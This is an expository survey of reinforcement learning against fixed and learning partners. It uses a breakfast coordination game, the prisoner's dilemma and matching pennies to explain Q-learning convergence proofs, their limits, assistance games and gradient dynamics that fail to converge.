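# Reinforcement learning against fixed and adaptive partners: when it converges, why it fails, and what follows for learning human values

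## Fixed and adaptive partners: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The best-known guarantees cover an agent on its own, in an environment where the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each result. But a driver shares the road with other drivers, and an AI assistant works with a user who picks up habits from working with it. If these others also learn, the odds change while the agent is still estimating them. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that most single-agent results no longer hold once several agents learn at the same time.

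### Who is learning

Suppose a person and a household assistant make breakfast together every morning. The person puts out milk or lemon while the assistant brews coffee or tea, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Coffee with milk is worth 3 to each of them, tea with lemon is worth 2, and any other pairing is worth nothing.

In the simplest case, only the person learns. The assistant brews coffee on seven mornings out of ten, at random, and never changes, so the person can learn from experience what to put on the table. *The value alignment problem as an interactive game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person facing an unchanging assistant is in effect solving a standard reinforcement learning problem. Since many standard methods provably solve such problems, the post concludes that it is reasonable to assume the person will find an optimal policy given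 enough time. A reply to the post rejects this assumption and argues that most of the difficulty lies there. The objection has merit because the proofs concern particular algorithms, and people may not learn the way those algorithms do.

The assistant may instead be the only one learning. The person's habits are fixed, and the assistant watches and adjusts to them. Much work on teaching robots by demonstration assumes this.

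Finally, both the person and the assistant may learn. The person starts putting out lemon because the assistant has been making tea, and the assistant then makes more tea because of the lemon. Each is learning from past behavior that the other has since changed. In all these cases, the *learner* is the agent whose convergence we are asking about, and the *partner* is the other party, whether friendly, hostile or indifferent.

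### Decision problems and games

The standard model of a single agent deciding over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The probabilities and rewards stay the same over time and depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose one person has a coffee tin that holds enough for one morning. When the tin is full, brewing gives a reward of 3 and empties it. When it is empty, a trip to the shop gives a reward of −1 and fills it, while staying in gives a reward of 0 and leaves it empty.

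A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Brew when the tin is full, shop when it is empty" is a policy. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Under the brew-and-shop policy, the two values depend on each other, with V(full) = 3 + γV(empty) and V(empty) = −1 + γV(full). Solving these equations gives V(empty) = (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, V(empty) is about 8.9, so the trip is worth making. With γ = 0.2, it is about −0.4, and the person does better to stay in and go without coffee forever. The two choices are equally good at γ = 1/3.

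A Markov game extends the MDP to two or more agents. They act at the same time, their joint action determines the probability of each next state, and each agent has its own reward function. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model, and many authors still call it a stochastic game. Suppose the assistant in the coffee example can also go to the shop. If both go, one trip is wasted, and if neither goes, there is no coffee tomorrow. What happens when the person stays in now depends on the assistant's policy. If the assistant shops on 70% of the mornings when the tin is empty, whatever the person does, staying in leads to a full tin with probability 0.7, and the person faces an MDP again. That probability changes if the assistant's habits change.

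A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against a given partner policy. At breakfast, if the assistant brews coffee with probability q, milk earns 3q on average and lemon earns 2(1 − q). Milk is the best response when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.7, for example, it earns 2.1 and lemon earns 0.6. At q = 0.4, milk, lemon and any mixture of the two are all best responses. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues write the optimal policy in a game as a function of the other agents' policies, so we can't say what is optimal for the learner until we specify the partner's policy.

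A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. The breakfast game has three equilibria. One is milk with coffee, worth 3. Another is lemon with tea, worth 2, where neither side can gain by switching alone, although both would gain by switching together. In the third, the person puts out milk with probability 0.4 and the assistant brews coffee with probability 0.4, which earns each of them 1.2 on average.

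Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In the proof, one set of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. Because any mixture of best responses is also a best response, and payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a set exists. Nash's theorem gives no procedure by which two learners would reach an equilibrium, and it does not select one when there are several.

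### What makes a partner fixed

Researchers call a partner "fixed" or "stationary" in more than one sense. In the strictest sense, the partner chooses its actions with the same probabilities every time a given state comes up. An assistant that brews coffee with a 70% chance each morning is fixed in this sense. Such a partner turns a Markov game into a Markov decision process (MDP) for the learner.

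A partner's fixed rule can also depend on earlier moves. The usual examples come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues count both rules as stationary because neither depends on the round number.

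Tit-for-tat looks erratic to a learner that ignores the past. Suppose the learner's payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A learner that compares only immediate payoffs finds defection better in every round, by 2 if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects. It misses that tit-for-tat will respond to each defection by defecting in the next round. Once the learner includes its own last move in the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 30 for cooperating throughout, about 26 for alternating between defection and cooperation, and 14 for defecting throughout.

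In a looser sense, a partner is fixed if its policy changes for a while and then settles, like an assistant that tries different brews for a month and then keeps to one. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso call a learner rational if, whenever the other players' policies converge to stationary ones, its own policy converges to a best response to them. A partner that changes its policy only slightly each round may never settle, because it can keep drifting forever.

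An adaptive partner changes its policy in response to what the learner has done. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe any partner by a function from the history of play to the policy it uses next. If the partner does not adapt, the function returns the same policy after every history. A learning algorithm can also be described this way, so formally it too is a fixed rule with memory. In practice, it differs from a rule like tit-for-tat in how much it remembers. Against tit-for-tat, the learner meets the same two situations repeatedly and can gather statistics on each, but a partner whose policy depends on the whole history may never put the learner in the same situation twice.

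### What can converge

A claim that learning "converges" may refer to the learner's value estimates, to the policies, or to average payoffs, and any of these can settle while another does not.

Value estimates are the numbers a learner keeps for how good each action is. The Q-learning algorithm, for instance, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience. If the assistant brews coffee with probability 0.4, milk and lemon are both worth 1.2. The person's estimates can approach 1.2 while small errors keep changing which option looks better, so the person never settles on which one to put out. But if the assistant brews coffee with probability 0.7, the person will settle on milk as soon as its estimate stays above lemon's, long before the estimates are accurate.

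Average payoffs can converge even when the policies don't. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each player always picks the best reply to the other's last move. From heads–heads, play moves to heads–tails, then tails–tails, then tails–heads, and then back to heads–heads. The players win alternate rounds, so both average payoffs tend to zero, which is what they would expect to earn in the game's only equilibrium, where each shows heads or tails with equal probability. But the players keep repeating this cycle, and either could win every round by noticing the pattern.

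Learning can converge to an outcome that is worse than the best one available. The breakfast partners' estimates, policies and payoffs can all stabilize at tea with lemon, so that they keep earning 2 when 3 was available.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

In the breakfast game the payoffs are given, but a real assistant usually has to find out what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. For example, an assistant that sees someone choose coffee over tea every morning can infer that coffee ranks high in that person's reward function.

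Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning alone to give a machine the right goals in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. First, an assistant that copies the reward function inferred from a person who likes coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Having the assistant maximise the person's reward easily fixes this. The harder flaw is that efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants an assistant to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are than to make a cup as quickly as possible.

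Their alternative is a game that carries the same name as the paper. It also goes by the name "assistance game", which Filan (2021) uses in introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell about this work. It is a Markov game in which a person H and an assistant R (for "robot") share one reward function that only the person knows. Formally it is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

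- S is the set of world states, such as what is in the kitchen and on the table.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. Each θ stands for one thing the person might want, for example a strong preference for coffee over tea.
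- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players and depends on θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it, so it serves as the assistant's first guess about the person.
- γ is the discount factor.

At the start, a state and a θ are drawn from P₀, and the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The assistant's policy depends only on past states and actions, so the person's actions are its evidence about θ. Because θ is fixed and the person knows it from the start, the definition does not cover someone who is still finding out what they like or whose tastes change along the way.

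Because both players share the same reward, the best pair of policies is well defined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding it reduces to a single-agent problem, in which the assistant's current probabilities for θ replace a full record of past events. The reduction assumes that someone can programme both players to follow an agreed plan, which the paper concedes is infeasible when one of them is a person.

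The same paper uses an example about office supplies to show why a fixed model of the person can fail. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the person simply makes whichever item is worth more, the assistant's best response is inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out which values of θ fit what it saw and acting on their average. If the person makes two staples, θ must be below one half and averages a quarter, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

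A person with θ = 0.49 barely prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, which add 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1 at first, but the assistant infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which add 50. More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each earns the most when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). The assistant's method is a best response to a person who demonstrates without considering what the assistant will learn, but demonstrating that way is not the person's best response to the method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they earn less immediate reward, and so to violate the assumption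 the assistant relies on to learn from them.

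## Why learning converges against a fixed partner

A learner can treat a fixed partner as part of its environment. The partner's actions may vary, but the odds of each action stay the same. Averaging over these odds turns the game into an ordinary decision problem, which standard algorithms provably solve.

### From a game to a decision problem

Consider a Markov game with one learner and one partner. In state s the learner takes action a and the partner takes action b. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the learner receives the reward R(s, a, b). A fixed partner takes action b in state s with a probability π(b | s) that never changes. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, average the transitions and the rewards over these probabilities:

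T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R_π(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The result is an MDP with the same states, learner actions and discount factor as the game.

Suppose the assistant in the coffee-tin game shops on 70% of the mornings when the tin is empty. With γ = 0.9, an empty tin is worth about 11.6 to a person who always stays in and about 8.9 to one who always shops, so staying in is the best response. If the assistant shops on fewer than about 47% of those mornings, the person does better by shopping. Only the averages differ between the two cases, not the rules of the game.

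Averaging leaves the probability of every sequence of states and learner's actions unchanged, so each of the learner's policies earns the same expected return in the MDP as in the game against this partner. An optimal policy in the MDP is therefore a best response. Zhu and Lin add that the learner always has a best response that picks a single action in each state and ignores past rounds. In matching pennies, for example, both players randomise in equilibrium, but if the partner shows heads 60% of the time, a learner who wins on a match does best to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 per round on average.

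The formulas contain the partner's action probabilities but not its rewards, so the learner doesn't have to know what the partner wants, or even that there is a partner. A hostile partner with a fixed policy is no harder to learn against than a friendly one. Garrido-Merchán (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026) classifies the reduction of a game to a Markov decision process as exact when the other agents' policies are fixed, and as only a resemblance when those agents are also learning.

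### The Q-learning rule and its conditions

If the learner knew the averaged transitions and rewards, it could calculate the best response directly. Usually it knows neither and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does this without building a model of the environment or the partner.

The algorithm estimates a number Q*(s, a) for every state and action. This is the discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays optimally from then on. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

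Q*(s, a) = R_π(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T_π(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Once the learner has the right numbers, it can play a best response by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning starts with a table of guesses. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose a person who lives alone with the coffee tin starts with zeros everywhere and uses α = 0.5. Brewing from a full tin gives a reward of 3, so the estimate for brewing rises to 1.5. The next day the person goes to the shop, which gives a reward of −1 but leads to a full tin, now estimated to be worth 1.5. The new evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35, so the estimate for shopping rises to 0.175. After these two updates,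 shopping looks better than staying in, because its estimate now includes part of the value of the brewing it makes possible.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its correct value Q*(s, a) with probability 1, under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate table entry for each combination.
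- The odds of each next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. A fixed partner satisfies this condition.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity over all the tries, while their squares add up to a finite number.

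The condition on step sizes requires them to shrink, but not too fast. If they never shrink, random variation in the results keeps moving the estimate around the right value. If they shrink too fast, the estimate stops moving before it gets there. A step size of 1/n on the nth try satisfies the condition, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the sum of the squares is about 1.64. A step size of 1/(n + 1)² shrinks too fast, and half of the initial guess stays in the estimate however many tries the learner makes.

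The learner has to keep trying every action because otherwise a few unlucky early results can leave it with a wrong estimate permanently. Suppose the assistant makes tea on 70% of mornings, so that lemon is worth 1.4 on average and milk 0.9. If a person tries lemon three times, there is a 2.7% chance that the assistant makes coffee every time, and the person estimates lemon's value as zero. If the person then stops trying lemon, that estimate is never corrected. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries may seem strong, but they note that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy with less.

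### Why the estimates converge

Learning converges against a fixed partner because each round of updating would bring the table closer to the right one if there were no noise, and the noise averages out with suitable step sizes.

For the first fact, imagine that the learner could calculate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation exactly. Let H be the operation that takes a table Q and replaces all its entries at once:

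(HQ)(s, a) = R_π(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T_π(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose we apply H to two tables whose entries differ by at most d. The reward term is the same for both, so it cancels. The highest value in any state differs by at most d between the tables, and so does any weighted average of these values. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks all distances this way a contraction.

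Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction like H leaves exactly one table unchanged, and that applying H repeatedly converges to that table from any starting table. That table is Q*, because a table satisfies the Bellman equation exactly when H leaves it unchanged. With γ = 0.9, 55 applications reduce an error of 30 to less than 0.1.

The learner can't apply H, because it doesn't know the averages. It sees one reward and one next state at a time. But each observation is right on average, so the update amounts to

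Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [(HQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) + noise],

where the noise has an average of zero given everything that has happened so far. In the breakfast game with coffee on 70% of mornings, milk is worth 2.1. On any one morning it earns either 3, which is 0.9 too high, or 0, which is 2.1 too low. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel. As the steps shrink, the remaining effect of the errors goes to zero, while the pull towards HQ keeps working because the step sizes add up to infinity.

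Watkins and Dayan's own proof instead uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the initial guesses on the bottom card. To take action a in state s, a player removes cards from the top until one matches s and a, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, continuing with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the matching initial guess, and the game ends.

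Watkins and Dayan show that the optimal values in this card game equal the current Q-learning estimates. They also show that, as the deck grows, the game's odds and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real ones too. The second step relies on old cards being as informative as new ones. This holds with a fixed partner, because the same odds produced every card. If the partner were learning, older cards would record habits it had since dropped.

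### From the 1992 proof to a computer-checked one

The card-game proof applies only to Q-learning. In 1994 Tsitsiklis treated Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the general theory of finding an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, and this approach has since become standard. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) returns to the card game and gives a proof for students that uses only one result from stochastic approximation.

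Other researchers have checked part of the argument by computer. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022) used Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They verified a theorem, published by Aryeh Dvoretzky in 1956, that gives general conditions for noisy step-by-step procedures to converge. They chose it partly because it implies that algorithms such as Q-learning converge, but they did not go on to prove that result in Coq.

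Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used another proof assistant, Lean 4, to prove that Q-learning itself converges. He did so because convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. He cites a peer-reviewed paper in which a major result was wrong, according to its published correction, and a standard textbook whose first edition had a serious gap that the second repaired.

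Convergence follows easily from Dvoretzky's theorem for early versions of Q-learning, which set the step size by counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state. The version in common use takes more work because it sets the step size from a single count of steps for the whole table. One then has to prove that the step sizes for each entry still add up to infinity, which depends on how often the learner returns to that entry. Zhang instead used a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund. In the form he needed, a nonnegative quantity goes to zero if, on average, it shrinks by a suitable fraction at each step, apart from errors with a finite sum. He applied the theorem to a measure of the distance between the estimates and Q*.

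Zhang's theorem holds under narrower conditions than the 1992 theorem. The learner must choose its actions by a fixed rule that lets it get from any combination of state and action to any other, without locking it into a regular cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang describes this range as a by-product of his proof method. Requiring a fixed rule is a more serious restriction, because a learner that increasingly favours the actions it estimates to be best changes its rule as it learns. Proofs on paper already cover this case, but Zhang expects that formalising it would need major changes to his framework.

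### Learning the right values and playing well

The convergence theorem applies to the values in the learner's table, not to the rewards the learner collects along the way. A person who tosses a coin every morning to choose between milk and lemon will eventually learn the exact value of each. But if the assistant makes coffee 70% of the time, the person will keep averaging a reward of 1.35 because they still choose by coin toss, even though they have learned that milk is better and always choosing it would average 2.1.

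Practical learners therefore mostly pick the option that looks best but keep exploring. If the person tosses a coin on one morning in ten and otherwise picks the option that looks better, the average reward rises to about 2.03 once the estimates are good. The remaining loss comes from the mornings when the coin picks the worse option.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, measure this trade-off for learners that act on their own changing estimates. Their learner picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise favours actions with higher estimates, to a degree set by a temperature parameter. They bound the gap between the learner's behaviour and optimal play by a sum, part of which shrinks as the estimates improve. The rest depends only on ε and the temperature, so more experience does not reduce it. Lowering both settings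 reduces this remainder but slows learning, because the learner then seldom tries the actions it currently rates as inferior.

A learner can achieve both aims in the long run by exploring less and less often. Suppose it explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. These probabilities add up to infinity, so a learner that keeps returning to every state still tries every action there infinitely often, while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero.

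### Learning to play against tit-for-tat

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, whether Q-learning finds the best response to tit-for-tat depends on what the learner records.

If the learner uses its own last move as the state, it faces an MDP with two states and no randomness. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are as follows.

| Learner's last move | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now |
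|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 |
| Defected | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 |

Cooperating is better in both states. After a defection, the learner does best by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round to restore cooperation. Q-learning converges to these four numbers, so a learner that acts on them ends up cooperating with tit-for-tat in every round.

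The margin after cooperation is only 0.7, and it depends on the discount factor. Cooperating twice earns 3 + 3γ, while defecting and then cooperating earns 5 + 0. Both leave the learner in the same state, so cooperating twice is better only if γ is above 2/3. Garrido-Merchán solves the same two-state problem with γ = 0.6 and finds that the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth about 7.8, against 7.5 for steady cooperation. He concludes more generally that if learners defect at one discount factor and cooperate at another, the experiment may have measured only the game's threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

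Now suppose the learner records no state and explores by choosing each move with equal probability. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, which is independent of its current one, so tit-for-tat cooperates half the time whatever the learner does now. Cooperating earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, while defecting earns 5 or 1, an average of 3. The learner's estimates settle at 28.5 for cooperating and 30 for defecting, so it learns to defect.

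Both estimates accurately summarise the learner's past rewards, but they don't predict what will happen when it acts on them. If it defects in every round, tit-for-tat does too, and the learner earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Exploring cooperation more often would not help. If the learner cooperates with probability p in each round regardless of the past, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p, which is always more. The partner is fixed and the algorithm is the same as before, but the learner fails because its state leaves out its own previous move, which tit-for-tat copies.

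### Limits of the guarantee

Convergence in the limit says nothing about speed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the early theory let the number of samples go to infinity while holding everything else fixed, and so gave little guidance on how much data a learner needs. In a more recent bound that they present, the learner can sample every state and action at will. If there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Q-learning brings every estimate within ε of its correct value after about

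SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes ten thousand times as many.

In the tit-for-tat problem, distinguishing a value of 30 from one of 29.3 requires errors below 0.35, or 0.07 after scaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 8 million samples, which would take about 22,000 years at one round a day. A learner needs far fewer against tit-for-tat, which never acts at random, because it can update its estimates in large steps. But the bound also has to cover partners whose behaviour is noisy.

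A learner that plays one continuous game has to wait for each situation to come up. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) shows that two things matter in this case: how often the rarest combination of state and action occurs, and how quickly the influence of the starting point fades. For example, a learner that cooperates with tit-for-tat 95% of the time defects twice in a row only once in 400 rounds, so it gathers evidence about defecting after a defection a hundred times more slowly than a learner that chooses at random. Nanda and Chen find that, for learners that follow their own estimates, the number of samples needed still grows with the inverse square of the error, but the other factors in their bound are worse. Such learners also converge more slowly in their simulations.

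Chen and colleagues report that methods that estimate a model and then plan with it can reach the best possible sample sizes in settings where standard Q-learning does not. Against a fixed partner, the model may be simple. A person who knows the breakfast payoffs only has to count how often the assistant makes coffee, because milk is the better choice whenever that happens more than 40% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, the chance that the person sees coffee on fewer than 40% of 20 mornings is about 0.1%.

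The theorem also requires the learner to store its values in a table, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Programs that learn to play video games from screen images use neural networks instead, so that experience in one situation changes the estimates for similar ones. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the values are stored in any form other than a table. Correcting one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but correcting one estimate in a network can make others worse, so the argument that every update brings the estimates closer to Q* no longer applies. Zhang's formal proof covers one method that uses a weighted sum of features instead of a table, but that method only evaluates a given policy and does not search for the best one.

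A learner can't always recover from a mistake. Grim trigger is a fixed partner that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. With γ = 0.9, cooperating with it throughout earns a discounted total of 30. A learner that defects once to see what happens gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of at most 14. It also can't learn any more about the cooperative state, because it can never return there. Nanda and Chen construct an environment in which the learner can't keep returning to every state, and prove that for some initial guesses the error stays above a fixed level forever, whatever the step sizes. Watkins and Dayan's theorem doesn't require the learner's experiences to form one continuous sequence, so a learner that can start again with a new copy of the partner can still meet its conditions. This is usually possible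 in a simulation, but not in a friendship or a business relationship.

Finally, the learner's state has to contain everything the partner's behaviour depends on. Zhu and Lin prove that if a partner's choices depend on the last K rounds, the learner can find a best response that also depends on the last K rounds. Against several partners, it needs to match the one with the longest memory. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so K rounds have 4^K histories, or more than a million for K = 10. Each history becomes a state, and the number of samples in the bound grows in proportion. If the partner's behaviour instead depends on something the learner can't observe, such as a mood, Garrido-Merchán shows that the learner faces a partially observable MDP, in which it has to infer part of the state from what it sees.

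A learner may need to remember more than any fixed number of rounds to respond best to an unknown partner, even when every possible partner follows a fixed rule with a short memory. Zhu and Lin show this for a partner drawn at random from a known group before each game, and they also show that the best response is computationally hard to calculate. The learner doesn't know which partner it has met, so it uses its early moves partly to find out.

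## How the guarantee fails when the partner learns, and which rules restore it

The convergence proof for Q-learning compares the learner's estimates with a single fixed table of correct values. If the partner is also learning, the correct values change while the learner is still approaching them. Convergence then depends on how fast the values change and what causes them to change.

### The moving fixed point

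Against a partner with policy π, the correct values are the fixed point of the Bellman operator H. H averages the rewards and transitions over π, so a different π gives a different fixed point. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, show this dependence by writing the other players' policies as a subscript on the correct values. In the breakfast game, if the person cares only about today's breakfast (γ = 0) and the assistant's probability of choosing coffee falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the correct value of milk falls from 2.1 to 0.9 and that of lemon rises from 0.6 to 1.4, so lemon becomes the best response.

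H remains a contraction, so without noise each update still brings the table closer to the values that are correct at that moment. But repeated updates may not converge, because the guarantee requires every update to have the same fixed point. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, give a simple example with two contractions on the number line, whose fixed points are 1 and −1. Each one moves a number to the opposite side of its fixed point, at 90% of the original distance. Applying them in turn, starting from 0, gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15 and so on, with the swings growing towards 19 in both directions.

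Q-learning takes small steps towards its target and does not jump past it, so it behaves better than this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner updates all its entries at once with step size α and that there is no noise. Let e be the largest error in the table, and let d be the most that any correct value changes before the next update. The next error is then at most

[1 − α(1 − γ)] e + d

With a fixed partner, d is zero and the error shrinks with every update. If d stays constant, the bound settles at d / (α(1 − γ)). For example, if the assistant's coffee probability changes by 0.001 every morning, the value of milk changes by 0.003, so d = 0.003. With γ = 0, a learner with α = 0.1 stays within 0.03 of the correct value, but one with α = 0.01 may be off by 0.3. Small steps average out noise but make the learner lag behind a changing partner.

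Csáji and Monostori study environments that vary around a fixed base MDP. If the variation goes to zero, Q-learning converges to the correct values of the base MDP under the usual conditions, even if the early changes were large. This result applies to the assistant that settles on one brew after a month of trying others.

Small variation that never stops leaves a bounded error. Suppose the transition probabilities eventually stay within ε of those in the base MDP and the average rewards stay within δ. If no reward is larger than R in size, the error is eventually at most

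4 / (1 − γ) × [γεR / (1 − γ)² + δ / (1 − γ)]

If the assistant's coffee probability stays within 0.01 of 0.7, the average rewards stay within 0.03 of their base values. With γ = 0, the bound is 0.12, far less than the difference of 1.5 between milk and lemon, so it guarantees the right choice. With γ = 0.9, the bound rises to 12, which is too large to guarantee this. The correct values still move by at most 0.3, so the bound is very loose for patient learners.

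A partner that learns may fit neither description. Its policy can swing from one extreme to the other, so there may be no base MDP that it stays close to. It also responds to the learner's updates. If the learner changes its policy by an amount proportional to α, and the partner reacts in proportion, d is also proportional to α. The ratio d/α then stays the same however small the steps are, so slower learning on both sides doesn't remove the error. A learner that always picks the option that looks best may also switch from milk to lemon after a tiny change in its estimates, which changes the correct values for its partner all at once.

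### Matching pennies under gradient learning

In matching pennies, two learners can keep adjusting to each other forever. The learner wins when the coins match. Let x be the learner's probability of showing heads minus one half, and let y be the same for the partner. Both are zero in equilibrium. The learner's average payoff is 4xy and the partner's is −4xy.

In gradient learning, each player shifts its probability in the direction that would raise its own average payoff if the other player's probability did not change. The learner's payoff rises by 4y for each unit increase in x, so with step size η the learner adds 4ηy to x at each step.

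Against a partner who shows heads 60% of the time, y is always 0.1. With η = 0.05, the learner's probability of heads rises by 2 percentage points at each step. Starting from 50%, it reaches 100%, which is the best response, after 25 steps and stays there.

If the partner also uses gradient learning, both variables change at once:

x ← x + 4ηy

y ← y − 4ηx

With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate 4y and y at the rate −4x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 8xy − 8xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) compares this kind of motion to an ideal pendulum, which swings without losing energy.

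With steps of finite size, the new squared distance is

(x + 4ηy)² + (y − 4ηx)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore moves the players further from equilibrium. With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, so the distance doubles after 36 steps. In the table, the learner starts at 60% heads and the partner at 50%.

| Step | Learner's chance of heads | Partner's chance of heads |
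|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 38% |
| 16 | 36% | 50% |
| 24 | 50% | 66% |
| 32 | 69% | 49% |

At step 86, the partner's probability of playing heads reaches 100%. It can't go higher, so from then on the players' probabilities keep circling near the edge of the possible range.

If the step sizes shrink over time so that their squares have a finite sum, as in the theorem for Q-learning, the players' distance from the equilibrium grows by only a finite amount in total. But the distance never decreases, so players who start away from the equilibrium don't reach it.

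Their average payoffs do converge. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves this for all games with two players and two actions each. With infinitely small steps, the policies either converge to a Nash equilibrium or keep moving while the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. In matching pennies, 4xy is positive for half of each circle and negative for the other half, so it averages zero. The paper also sketches a proof for step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Each player has to know the payoffs and see the other player's current probabilities, which is more than most learners can observe.

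The same analysis shows that gradient learners with a common payoff don't circle. In the breakfast game, they settle on milk with coffee if their starting probabilities of milk and coffee add up to more than 0.8, and on lemon with tea if the sum is less. So two partners who want the same thing can converge to the worse breakfast just because of where they started.

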